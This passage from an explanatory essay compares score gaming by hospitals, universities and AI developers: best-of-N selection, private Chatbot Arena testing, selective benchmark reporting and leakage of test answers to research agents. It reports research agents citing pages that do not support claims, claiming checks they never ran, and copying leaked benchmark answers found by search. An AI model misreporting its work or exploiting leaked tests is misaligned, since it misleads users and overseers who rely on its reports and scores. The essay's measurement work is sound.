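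These schools could report every figure truthfully, unlike Columbia University, which later admitted giving U.S. News inaccurate data. If a school called students part-time who took a nearly full load of classes, that would be closer to relabelling.

### The best of twenty identical agents

Developers of AI products can select among versions of their own product. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a research agent, all equally good, with a true average score of 50. Each test adds some luck, typically about 2 points up or down (one standard deviation). The company tests every version once and publishes the highest score. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the expected result is

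$$E[\text{best of } N] = \mu + \sigma\, m_N$$

where $\mu$ is the true score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the luck and $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested | $m_N$ | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 53.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 54.5 |

If the company tests 20 versions of an agent whose true score is 50 and publishes the highest result, it can expect to publish 53.7. A rival that tests an agent with a true score of 52 once would publish a lower score than the company about 78% of the time. If the company tested its winning version again, the expected score would be 50.

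An AI agent's score can realistically vary by two points through luck. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points in their overall scores. Research agents' scores can also vary because the same search can return different pages. *TaxoBench* (2026) found that models' scores varied more when they had to search for papers than when they all received the same ones, although the strongest and weakest agents kept the same ranks.

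In simulations, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that publishing the best of three attempts inflated a score by 1.5 points, and publishing the best of fifty inflated it by 4.0. The problem is milder on leaderboards where everyone submits once, but whoever comes first has probably still had some good luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated that this luck had inflated one model's score by 0.9 points.

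### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The platform, now called Arena, lets developers test unreleased models under false names and see the results privately.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected examples of these contests between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's entries on a separate image leaderboard brought its total to 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor whose models had appeared on the leaderboard, and they began the study after concluding that Arena was showing one of those models to users too rarely.

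They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores still gains from luck within that margin. The researchers also simulated the advantage, which they gave as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena had a stronger objection here, that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank towards zero as new users voted.

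Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that versions of a model can differ in quality as well as luck, and that helping a developer find the best one is part of what a benchmark is for. A developer who picks the version with the highest $\mu$ in the formula has improved its product, but picking the luckiest draw improves only the score. In practice, most searches do some of both, and a fresh test of the winner separates the gain in quality from the luck.

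In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison argued that Arena's first response didn't address the main complaint, that developers could try dozens of models and leave the losing scores unpublished. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many versions each developer had tested and how they scored. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. That would remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions the developer had tested.

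A developer can also select what gets counted by testing one version of a model and releasing another. Meta customised its high-ranking Llama 4 entry on Arena to please human voters, and released a different version to the public. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By April 2026 Arena required developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested was the one they would release.

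Research-agent benchmarks may be easier to exploit in this way. Developers can score their own reports before submitting them to DeepResearch Bench, so they could run an agent five times on each task and submit only the best report for each. Scores vary much more on a single task than in the overall average, where good and bad results partly cancel out. In *Accelerate Bench*, the same agent's score on the same task varied by 7 to 13 points on average. If research reports varied by 7 points, choosing the best of five for each task would add about 8 points to the overall score. Choosing the best of five complete runs would add 2.3 points if overall scores varied by 2 points between runs.

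Some of that gain would disappear when the maintainers reran the judge, because the judge would have overrated some of the reports the developer picked. The rest would come from better reports. Customers would still typically get worse reports than the score suggested, since they would receive a single report instead of the best of five. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this.

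### Reporting only the favourable benchmarks

Suppose two equally good agents compete on ten benchmarks and each wins five. If each company's launch announcement includes only the five its agent won, both companies can truthfully present a table in which their agent always comes first.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because a score can be missing for several reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The best models now get nearly everything right on these tests, so readers lose little without the scores. In other cases, a developer might omit a benchmark because it costs too much to run or the result was embarrassing.

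The best statistical evidence is mildly reassuring. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks they don't. If developers were choosing flattering benchmarks, their models should look better on the reported ones. The differences between the two estimates weren't much larger than those produced by splitting the benchmarks at random. But a benchmark counted as reported if any leading developer had published one score on it, so the comparison could miss a company that reported a benchmark for a model that did well and left it out for the next one.

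Readers usually have no second set of results to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little.

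Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. For 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had tested, the developers' reports gave none of these settings, and the outsiders' gave 16.6% on average. Poor documentation makes it much easier to hide a bad result, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

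A company can also choose which of its rivals' scores to print. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in September 2026. Many of the numbers came from other companies' announcements or from public leaderboards. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's figure was higher than Meta's, at 75.4% against 68.3%, so Meta wasn't consistently understating its rival's scores. Marie thinks the differences came from factors such as the software around the model, the tools it could use or the version of the benchmark. The danger is that a company tunes all of these for its new model and compares the result with a rival's old score, obtained without that tuning.

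### Leaving tasks out of the average

Agents sometimes crash, run out of time or return nothing. Suppose an agent averages 60 points on the 90 tasks it finishes and fails to produce a report on the other 10. Counting the failures as zero gives an average of 54, while leaving them out gives 60. The 60 describes only the reports the agent finishes, so a user who wants to know what to expect needs the 54.

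Excluding tasks can be reasonable if the researchers disclose it and treat every agent alike. *GameAnything* (2026), which tests agents that build video games, marks some of its results as covering only the 38 of 40 tasks for which all nine agents had valid scores. This compares all the agents on the same tasks, though it can still favour an agent whose failures caused the missing scores.

Many research-agent results leave out most of the tasks because running them all is expensive. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports that nearly all earlier papers on one web-search benchmark used a random subset. It also reports testing its own agent on 200 of the 680 questions, then running the full set with one model and finding that the sample was reliable.

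A random sample is fair if the researchers draw it once, before seeing any scores. For an agent that answers half the questions correctly, a sample of 200 would typically miss the result on the full set by about three points. A developer who drew several samples and reported the best would get the same kind of boost as one who tested several versions. To rule this out, readers would need to know which questions the developer chose and when. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave all eight agent benchmarks it examined half marks for identifying their version and subset. None of the eight reported the cost of running the agents, which might have given readers some idea of how many attempts the researchers had made.

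## Relabelling and misreporting

A hospital, university or research agent can also raise its score by changing how it describes what it did. In relabelling, the person keeping the record has discretion over which category a case belongs in, whereas misreporting means stating something false.

There is no sharp line between relabelling and misreporting. Suppose a hospital loses money whenever it readmits a patient within a month of discharge. One man comes back with mild heart failure. His doctor thinks a night of monitoring might be enough and records him as under observation, which the rules allow. A second patient clearly needs four days of treatment, but the doctor records the patient as under observation because the hospital has told its doctors to do this for everyone who returns within a month. The hospital formally admits a third patient, then changes the date of her first discharge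 so that the month appears to be over. None of the three counts towards the hospital's readmission rate, but the first record is an honest judgment, the second is debatable, and the third is false.

Relabelling can also make records more accurate, but even then the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

### Patients who return without being readmitted

In March 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, under which Medicare cuts payments to hospitals whose patients come back within 30 days more often than expected. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penalties began in October 2012, capped at 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments, and the cap later rose to 3%. Readmission rates fell, and many people credited the programme.

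An observation stay is hospital care that Medicare treats as an outpatient visit. It often takes place in an ordinary ward, and the patient may have to pay more of the bill and lose Medicare cover for a nursing home afterwards. A return to hospital for observation doesn't count as a readmission, and neither does a return after an observation stay. Suppose 100 patients go home after treatment for heart failure and 22 return within a month. If the hospital places three of the 22 under observation instead of admitting them, its readmission rate falls from 22% to 19%, although just as many patients came back.

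Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), which campaigns for public health insurance, brought the accusation to the press in *Hospitals game Medicare readmission rules, avoiding fines but penalizing patients* (2015). Two of its founders, David Himmelstein and Steffie Woolhandler, used Medicare data to argue that 36% of the claimed fall in readmissions between 2010 and 2013 was just a shift to observation stays. Among heart attack patients, readmissions fell by 1.8 percentage points, but observation stays rose by 0.7 points and emergency visits by 1.2.

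Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), researchers at the federal health department, disagreed after studying 3,387 hospitals from 2007 to 2015. For the three penalised conditions, readmissions fell from 21.5% to 17.8% while observation stays after discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. But observation stays had been rising at about the same pace before the law, whereas readmissions began to fall much faster soon after it passed. Readmissions also didn't fall more at hospitals where observation stays rose more.

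In a letter, Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016) objected to treating the two trends as unrelated, since readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays had risen by 2.1. A steady rise in observation stays makes the readmission rate look better even if the penalties didn't speed up that rise. Zuckerman and colleagues had good evidence about how hospitals responded to the law, but their critics were asking how far the published rate overstated the drop in returning patients.

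The best answer to the critics' question comes from Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*. They calculated the readmission rate twice from a 20% sample of Medicare records, which covered 8.9 million hospital stays. The first calculation used Medicare's definition, and the second counted observation stays both as first stays and as returns. Between the months before the law and the years after penalties began, the rate for the penalised conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points on the first calculation and 0.66 on the second. About 55% of the apparent improvement therefore came from leaving out observation stays. With observation stays counted, the penalised conditions improved no more than other conditions did.

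Most of the same researchers then tested whether the penalties had caused the growth in observation stays. In *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023) found that these stays rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospitalisations for the penalised conditions, and from 4.2% to 5.8% for similar conditions without penalties. Once the penalties were in force, the monthly rise was faster for the penalised conditions, but only by 0.02 percentage points.

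The sums involved also suggest that readmission penalties were not why hospitals put more patients under observation. Wright and colleagues note that recording an admission as observation can cut the hospital's payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of a hospital's Medicare patient revenue. Hospitals had more to fear from the contractors who audit Medicare claims. They looked for short admissions that hospitals should have billed as observation, and in 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments of all kinds, compared with $521 million in readmission penalties in 2022. A hospital worried about auditors would put more patients under observation whether or not their condition carried a readmission penalty, which is roughly what happened.

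Some hospitals may still have used observation stays to avoid readmissions. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation which found that heart failure patients at hospitals that escaped penalties were significantly more likely to get an observation stay if they returned just before the 30-day limit than just after it, a difference that is hard to explain medically.

The improvement was real but modest, and relabelling made it look about twice as large in the published rate. The episode is weak evidence that hospitals game their scores, because most of the relabelling probably had another cause.

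### More diagnoses for the same patients

Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill each hospital's patients are, so a hospital's adjusted rate falls when staff record more illnesses, even if care stays the same. The same is true of New York's adjusted death rates for bypass surgery.

In January 2011, Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses it accepted on each hospital claim from 9 to 24. The change came after Congress had passed the readmissions law but before the first penalties, when adjusted readmission rates were falling fastest.

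The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, a press account, describes a study of 6.3 million admissions led by the surgeon Andrew Ibrahim. The study attributed 63% of the fall in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at hospitals subject to the penalties and by 20% in a comparison group. The researchers said they couldn't tell how much of the increase was gaming and how much reflected sicker patients. Hospitals might also have recorded too few illnesses before.

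Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, traced the rise in recorded diagnoses to a new electronic form that could hold more of them. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most the old form could hold. Two months later, only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed. Hospitals trying to make their patients look sicker would probably have added diagnoses to those shorter claims too, since even the old form had room for them.

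Gaming the formula would also have been difficult, because it relied mainly on diagnoses from the year before the admission and ignored many that staff recorded only during it. A hospital would have had to exaggerate the illnesses of patients who might never return with heart failure. The rise was larger at penalised hospitals, but Ody and colleagues point out that patients there with the targeted conditions already had more illnesses to record.

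They then recalculated the adjusted rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. After the law passed, the decline in readmissions had sped up by 1.04 percentage points a year with every diagnosis included, but by only 0.54 points with nine, so the longer form accounted for 48% of the change. The rest was no larger than the improvement in two comparison groups, once the researchers allowed for the groups' different starting rates. The programme either did nothing or improved care everywhere by about half as much as people had thought.

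Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness*, tested whether the extra diagnoses were informative. In 48 million hospital discharges, the number of recorded conditions increased by about 18% when the limit rose, and by nearly the same proportion for penalised and other diagnoses. They then compared patients who were readmitted with patients who weren't, and measured how often a model gave the readmitted patient in a pair the higher risk. Guessing would score 50%. Including recorded conditions improved the score by 3.8 points before the change and 4.7 after it. The extra codes therefore added little predictive value, though an illness can be real without making readmission more likely.

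One of their results does suggest deliberate coding. Medicare was also paying hospitals to adopt electronic records, which can make it easier to add diagnoses. After hospitals qualified for those payments, patients with penalised diagnoses had about 0.2 more recorded conditions on average, while the number for other patients fell very slightly. Sukul and colleagues suggest that the penalties motivated hospitals to record more conditions and that the new systems made this possible.

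MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, defends the programme. Its strongest evidence is that the raw readmission rate, which diagnosis codes can't affect, fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. MedPAC also thinks admitted patients had become sicker, because hospitals were treating more of the milder cases without admitting them. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per person fell by 9% for heart failure and 22% for pneumonia. If so, some of the added diagnoses described a real change.

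A raw readmission rate still leaves out patients who return for observation. Sabbatini and colleagues dealt with both problems, since they used at most nine diagnoses per claim, so the 55% they attribute to observation stays is on top of whatever the longer form contributed. The studies cover different periods and define the improvement differently, so multiplying their percentages wouldn't give a reliable total. But recording changes probably account for well over half of the improvement that Medicare's adjusted rates seemed to show.

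### Columbia's figures

Columbia University rose from 18th in the U.S. News ranking in 1988, when it first appeared, to 2nd in the 2022 edition. To find out why, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wrote *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), which compares the figures Columbia gave U.S. News with the university's other records.

| Measure | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure | His main source |
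|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | Online class directory |
| Classes with 50 or more students | 8.9% | 10.6% to 12.4% | Online class directory |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | at most 96% | College bulletin |
| Non-medical faculty who are full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% | Columbia's report to the government |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | Enrolment and staffing figures |

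Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. For class sizes, Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet of courses from the directory. Only classes with at least one undergraduate count, and the directory didn't show which classes had any. He therefore did the calculation twice, first assuming that undergraduates took none of the 939 uncertain classes, all graduate-level, and then that they took all of them. Even the result more favourable to Columbia was almost 16 points below the university's own figure.

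The gap in full-time faculty came from the part-timers. Columbia reported 173 of them to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government, although its two counts of full-timers, 1,601 and 1,583, nearly agreed. A part-timer counts as a third of a full-timer, so the government figures give

$$\frac{1{,}583}{1{,}583 + 1{,}662/3} = 74.1\%.$$

U.S. News leaves out a few small groups, such as people filling in for professors on sabbatical, but Thaddeus thought they were too small to explain the difference. This measure made up only 1% of the ranking, while class size made up 8%.

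The student–faculty ratio is closer to relabelling. Under the guidelines, universities should count graduate students unless their programmes are entirely separate from undergraduate teaching. Thaddeus counted 13,727 students and 1,207 full-time faculty, or about 11 to 1. Including part-time faculty would lower the ratio to a little over 8 to 1 if they were as common in those departments as in the government figures. Columbia seems to have reached 6 to 1 by leaving out graduate students, but Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities appeared to do the same. Universities that followed the guidelines looked worse.

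Columbia's accounts involved more discretion. Columbia told the government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20. Its financial statements listed about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, plus $1.2 billion for patient care, which Columbia didn't list in its report to the government. Both sets of accounts have the same total, $5,037,252,000. They follow different accounting rules, so neither is necessarily false.

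The choice of label still mattered, because spending per student made up 10% of the ranking. U.S. News counted research spending only in proportion to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia. A dollar recorded as instruction therefore counted about three times as much as one recorded as research. New York University, which spent far more on patient care, didn't appear to count it as instruction.

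Columbia reported its graduation rate correctly, but the figure was selective because U.S. News's ranking rules excluded transfer students. Transfers made up over 30% of Columbia's new undergraduates and graduated less often than the others. Including them would have lowered the rate from 96% to 92%, and Columbia's position on that measure from 6th to 26th.

In June 2022 Columbia's provost, Mary Boyce, announced that the university would not send U.S. News any data that year while it reviewed its figures. Her statement credits Thaddeus with raising the questions. KTVZ reported that in September she conceded errors on class size and faculty degrees, which she blamed on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". Columbia also began publishing the standard data sheets that most of its rivals already released.

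The next ranking put Columbia 18th, according to the local news site I Love the Upper West Side. The drop of 16 places doesn't show how much the errors had raised Columbia's earlier rank, because the university had withheld its data.

Students sued, saying that the false figures had persuaded them to enrol and let Columbia overcharge them. In June 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million, subject to a judge's approval. Stempel reported for Reuters that the settlement covered about 22,000 students. If all of them applied, each would get around $273 after legal fees, according to TaxProf Blog (2025). Columbia said that it "deeply regrets deficiencies in prior reporting", as quoted in the same post.

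Thaddeus's comparisons show that some figures were wrong, but they can't show why. An official might have invented a number, misread the guidelines or reused an old method without checking it. The settlement didn't establish the reason either.

### Temple's business school

A criminal case over Temple University's business school did establish intent. The school had told U.S. News that every new student in its online MBA program had submitted scores from the standard admission test, when only about a fifth had. U.S. News ranked the program first in the country four years in a row. In November 2021 a federal jury convicted the school's former dean, Moshe Porat, of conspiracy and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

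Porat could not defend his reporting as a matter of judgement, because whether a student has submitted a test score is a fact, unlike the boundary between teaching and patient care at a medical school. Prosecutors also had to prove that he intended to deceive. Few disputes over rankings are prosecuted, so convictions are a poor guide to how common deliberate misreporting is.

### Citations, claims of checking and caveats

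Research agents can misdescribe their own work in at least three ways. The first is citing a page that doesn't support the sentence. Suppose a report says a drug halved relapses in a trial of 400 patients. If the linked page is about a different drug, the citation is plainly false. If the page describes the right trial but says only that relapses "fell substantially", one judge might accept the citation and another might not, so borderline cases can be labelled generously, as with observation stays.

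An agent can also claim a check it didn't do. It might write that it confirmed a company's revenue against the annual accounts when it never opened them. That sentence could earn credit under a rubric that rewards cross-checking, and an ordinary citation check wouldn't catch the false claim if the cited news article gave the right figure. This misreporting is easier to prove than most misreporting by institutions, because a complete log of the agent's searches would show which pages it opened.

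Boilerplate caveats are harder to classify. "These findings may not apply in every setting, and more research is needed" is true of almost any report, so it isn't misreporting. But a report can earn credit for acknowledging limitations this way without identifying which finding is shaky. The safety disclaimers that multiplied in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment were similar. Han and colleagues found that research agents often failed to state what their reports covered and what they assumed. A developer could raise that score by having the agent carefully describe each report's limits, but adding the same standard paragraph to every report could also raise it.

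In 2025 Du and colleagues measured unsupported citations by having a model pair each claim in a report with its link and judge whether the linked page supported the claim. The model judged about 90% of the citations in Perplexity's reports to be supported, and around 80% of those in Google's and OpenAI's. Google's reports averaged 111 supported citations, which implies roughly 25 unsupported ones per report.

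This method misses claims without a link of their own. Han and colleagues' program also looks for sources elsewhere in the report. In their example, one sentence says that solar cells have reached efficiencies above 45% and gives a source. The next sentence attributes the increase to the layering of materials but has no citation, so the program checks it against the previous sentence's source. The program doesn't check claims it can't find a source for, such as a later statement that the panels could survive a Category 4 hurricane.

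On accurate and reliable evidence, the products scored as follows out of ten:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent | 6.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary web search | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-235B's research agent | 6.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's research agent | 5.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent | 5.90 |

These scores combine several measures, so 6.97 doesn't mean sources supported 69.7% of the claims. Claude did worse as a research agent than with ordinary search, which suggests that a more elaborate research process doesn't guarantee better-supported claims. Small gaps between products may not reflect real differences, because the checker makes mistakes. When compared with expert labels, the checker scored about 87 out of 100 at judging whether sources supported claims, and 79 at deciding which claims it could check.

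Neither study compared agents before and after training on a rubric, so these results can't show that rubrics cause unsupported citations. A model might misread a page or attach the wrong link. But scoring can give developers little reason to fix the problem. DeepResearch Bench leaves its citation check out of the quality score, so an agent loses no quality marks for a false citation unless the judge notices it while marking something else.

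## Finding the test or its answers in advance

Leakage occurs when test questions, criteria or answers reach the system being tested. It is a bigger problem for research agents than for universities or hospitals. A college that has read the U.S. News formula must still graduate more students, or claim that it did, and a hospital can't lower its death rate by looking up information. A research agent's job is to find information and write it down, and developers often publish benchmarks on the same web that the agents search. An agent that copies a published answer can therefore look much like one that did the research.

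An agent can find a test question online without trying to cheat. If it searches for the question's key phrases, the results may include a page that contains the question itself. In everyday use this is helpful, because someone whose question has already been answered online wants the agent to find that answer. In a test, finding the answer raises the score without showing how the agent would handle a question that has no published answer.

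### Three levels of contamination

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and divided it into three levels. At the first level, the agent's search returns a link that contains the benchmark's name or leads to a site known for hosting datasets or exam questions. At the second, the agent retrieves the wording of a benchmark question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. At the third, it retrieves both the question and the correct answer.

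Most of the tests used Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, because its logs record every search and every page it opens. The agent answered 6,803 questions, nearly all multiple choice, from six medical benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Any level | Question without answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 5.5% | 24.3% |
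| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The "any level" column probably overstates the problem, because Wang and colleagues detected the first level by matching web addresses against a list of terms that included general words such as "test" and "question". The last column is more reliable. A language model judged whether each page gave the answer, and when people checked its positive verdicts on MedQA, about 95% were correct. On a sample from Medbullets, all its positive verdicts were correct, but it missed about a sixth of the cases that people found.

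The agent found answers to 9% of all the questions, but to only 2.4% of those outside MedMCQA. MedMCQA's rate was higher because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many exam-preparation sites reproduce. Newer benchmarks had fewer leaked answers, but each had some.

### From exposure to inflated scores

The effect on a score depends on how often the agent finds an answer and how many of those questions it would otherwise have got wrong:

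$$\text{inflation} = p\,(a_{\text{found}} - a_{\text{unaided}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions whose answers the agent finds, $a_{\text{found}}$ is its accuracy on those questions, and $a_{\text{unaided}}$ is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leaked answers.

Google's Gemini agent shows why $p$ alone can mislead. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But its accuracy on all 100 was 97% without web search and 99% with it, so leaked answers could have helped only a little. Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, had a leakage rate of 9%, and search raised its accuracy from 92% to 93%.

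Leaked answers mattered more for Tongyi's agent on MedMCQA. It got about 95% right on the 507 questions whose answers it found, but nobody knows how it would have done on them without the leaks. Assuming it would have got 84% right, as it did on questions where it reached only the first level, the leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score. Assuming 72%, its accuracy on the whole benchmark without search, they added about 5.4 points. Search raised the score by 15 points in total, so most of the gain probably came from legitimate research.

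Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated accuracy most on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, by 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on those with no sign of leakage (20.8%). The comparison assumes that both groups were equally difficult. The agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them can't have added more than about two points. The rest of the gap would have to come from differences in difficulty or from useful hints on the other pages.

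The logs give more direct evidence that the agent used what it found. On MedQA, its working answer was correct 8% of the time before it retrieved a leaked answer and 90% on the next turn. The 8% is too low because the researchers counted turns with no working answer as wrong, but the increase is still large. In one log, the agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and abandoned its earlier line of reasoning.

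An agent that searches only curated sources can also find leaked answers. Valyu's agent, which is one such agent, found none for the 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from abstracts in the medical database PubMed, which Valyu searches. They report a leakage rate of 65% in one passage and 78% in another. However, PubMedQA is a debatable example because its usual format gives the system the abstract along with the question.

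### Answers found and answers remembered

A better way to measure how much leaks inflate scores is to rerun an agent with the leaked material blocked. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with five agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts with short answers. It counted a run as leaked if the agent had tried to reach benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the content the agent retrieved closely matched the question.

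| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy on those questions, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

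For Agents-A1, the formula gives 11.2% × (91.6 − 46.5), or about 5.1 points, which is the drop in its overall score. The other agents lost much less, and the ranking of the five didn't change. Drops of half a point or less could easily be due to chance. Some of the larger ones might also reflect the loss of legitimate sources, since the filters blocked whole categories of pages.

Pang and colleagues had a stake in the result, though that doesn't make the correction wrong. Their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6% with the filters on, which is below Agents-A1's score before blocking and above its score afterwards. A few points of leakage can therefore reverse a comparison between two products.

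Blocking pages doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training, which Pang and colleagues call internal leakage. They gave models the BrowseComp questions with no web search and no access to local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them correctly, while a group of open models built on Qwen3.5-35B averaged 1.5%.

The 28% could mean that GPT-5.5 memorised the test's questions and answers, or that it knows a great many obscure facts, which is the explanation Pang and colleagues favour. Only broad knowledge would also help with new questions. Either way, BrowseComp would overstate the model's skill at searching, because a model that already suspects the answer just has to confirm it.

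### Agents that came across the benchmark

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 tests of AI agents on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for shortcuts. They report that agents looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. On AssistantBench, a set of everyday web-research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent reached a correct answer in the published dataset or a research paper.

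Their examples are milder than that summary suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but carried on without using it, and GPT-4.1 found the answer in a summary of a paper but decided to work on the task anyway. In a third example, Claude noted that the dataset was for testing AI agents. These cases show that agents can come across a test and sometimes recognise it, but they are weak evidence that agents routinely copy the answers. The researchers needed the logs because the final score wouldn't distinguish an agent that copied from one that did the work. Outsiders usually can't get full logs for commercial research agents.

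Leakage can also come from the people running the test. Kapoor and colleagues used a ready-made agent from the official code for TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. After spending about $1,000 on the runs, they found that the agent's instructions included examples from the test, so they discarded the results.

### A penalty for citing the source article

A leaked answer helps with only one question on a short-answer benchmark such as MedQA or BrowseComp, but a leaked article could help a report meet dozens of criteria in DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from published expert articles. Li and colleagues couldn't control what closed products searched, so they listed blocked articles in the prompt. This didn't keep every agent away from the articles, and the researchers warn that the instruction itself might affect performance.

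They therefore added a check at the scoring stage. For each criterion, the judge looks for supporting sentences in the report. Under the rule on the project page, it gives −1 instead of 1 if those sentences rely on a blocked article. The original paper describes a milder rule, which excludes such passes from the score and records how often they occur.

The penalty for citing the blocked article could change a score substantially. A report that meets 35 of 70 criteria would score 50% without a penalty. If the supporting sentences for five of those criteria cite the blocked article, counting each of the five as zero would lower the score to 30/70, or 43%. Counting each as minus one would lower it to 25/70, or 36%.

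Both rules depend on what the report cites, so the penalty falls only on agents that disclose using the article. If an agent doesn't cite it, the judge can't tell whether the agent read the article and left it out of the references or remembered it from training. The judge also can't tell whether an agent found a primary study independently or through the article's bibliography. Following a bibliography to the original study is good practice in ordinary research.

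Li and colleagues recommend that developers block the articles in the search tool, which would stop agents from opening them during the test but not from recalling them from training. Meituan describes the −1 rule in its September 2026 comparison, in which agents could still search the public web. A private test set would deal with more of the problem, since neither the questions nor the criteria would be online.

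### Hospitals during inspection weeks

Hospital staff know when they are being inspected, although the inspections don't leak answers. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice every 18 to 36 months. According to AcademyHealth, a health research organisation, the visits last a week, employees know when one is under way, and hospitals often train them to be ready.

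*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to test whether patients admitted during an inspection fared differently from those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The hospitals didn't choose the inspection dates, so the two groups should have been similar, and their recorded characteristics were.

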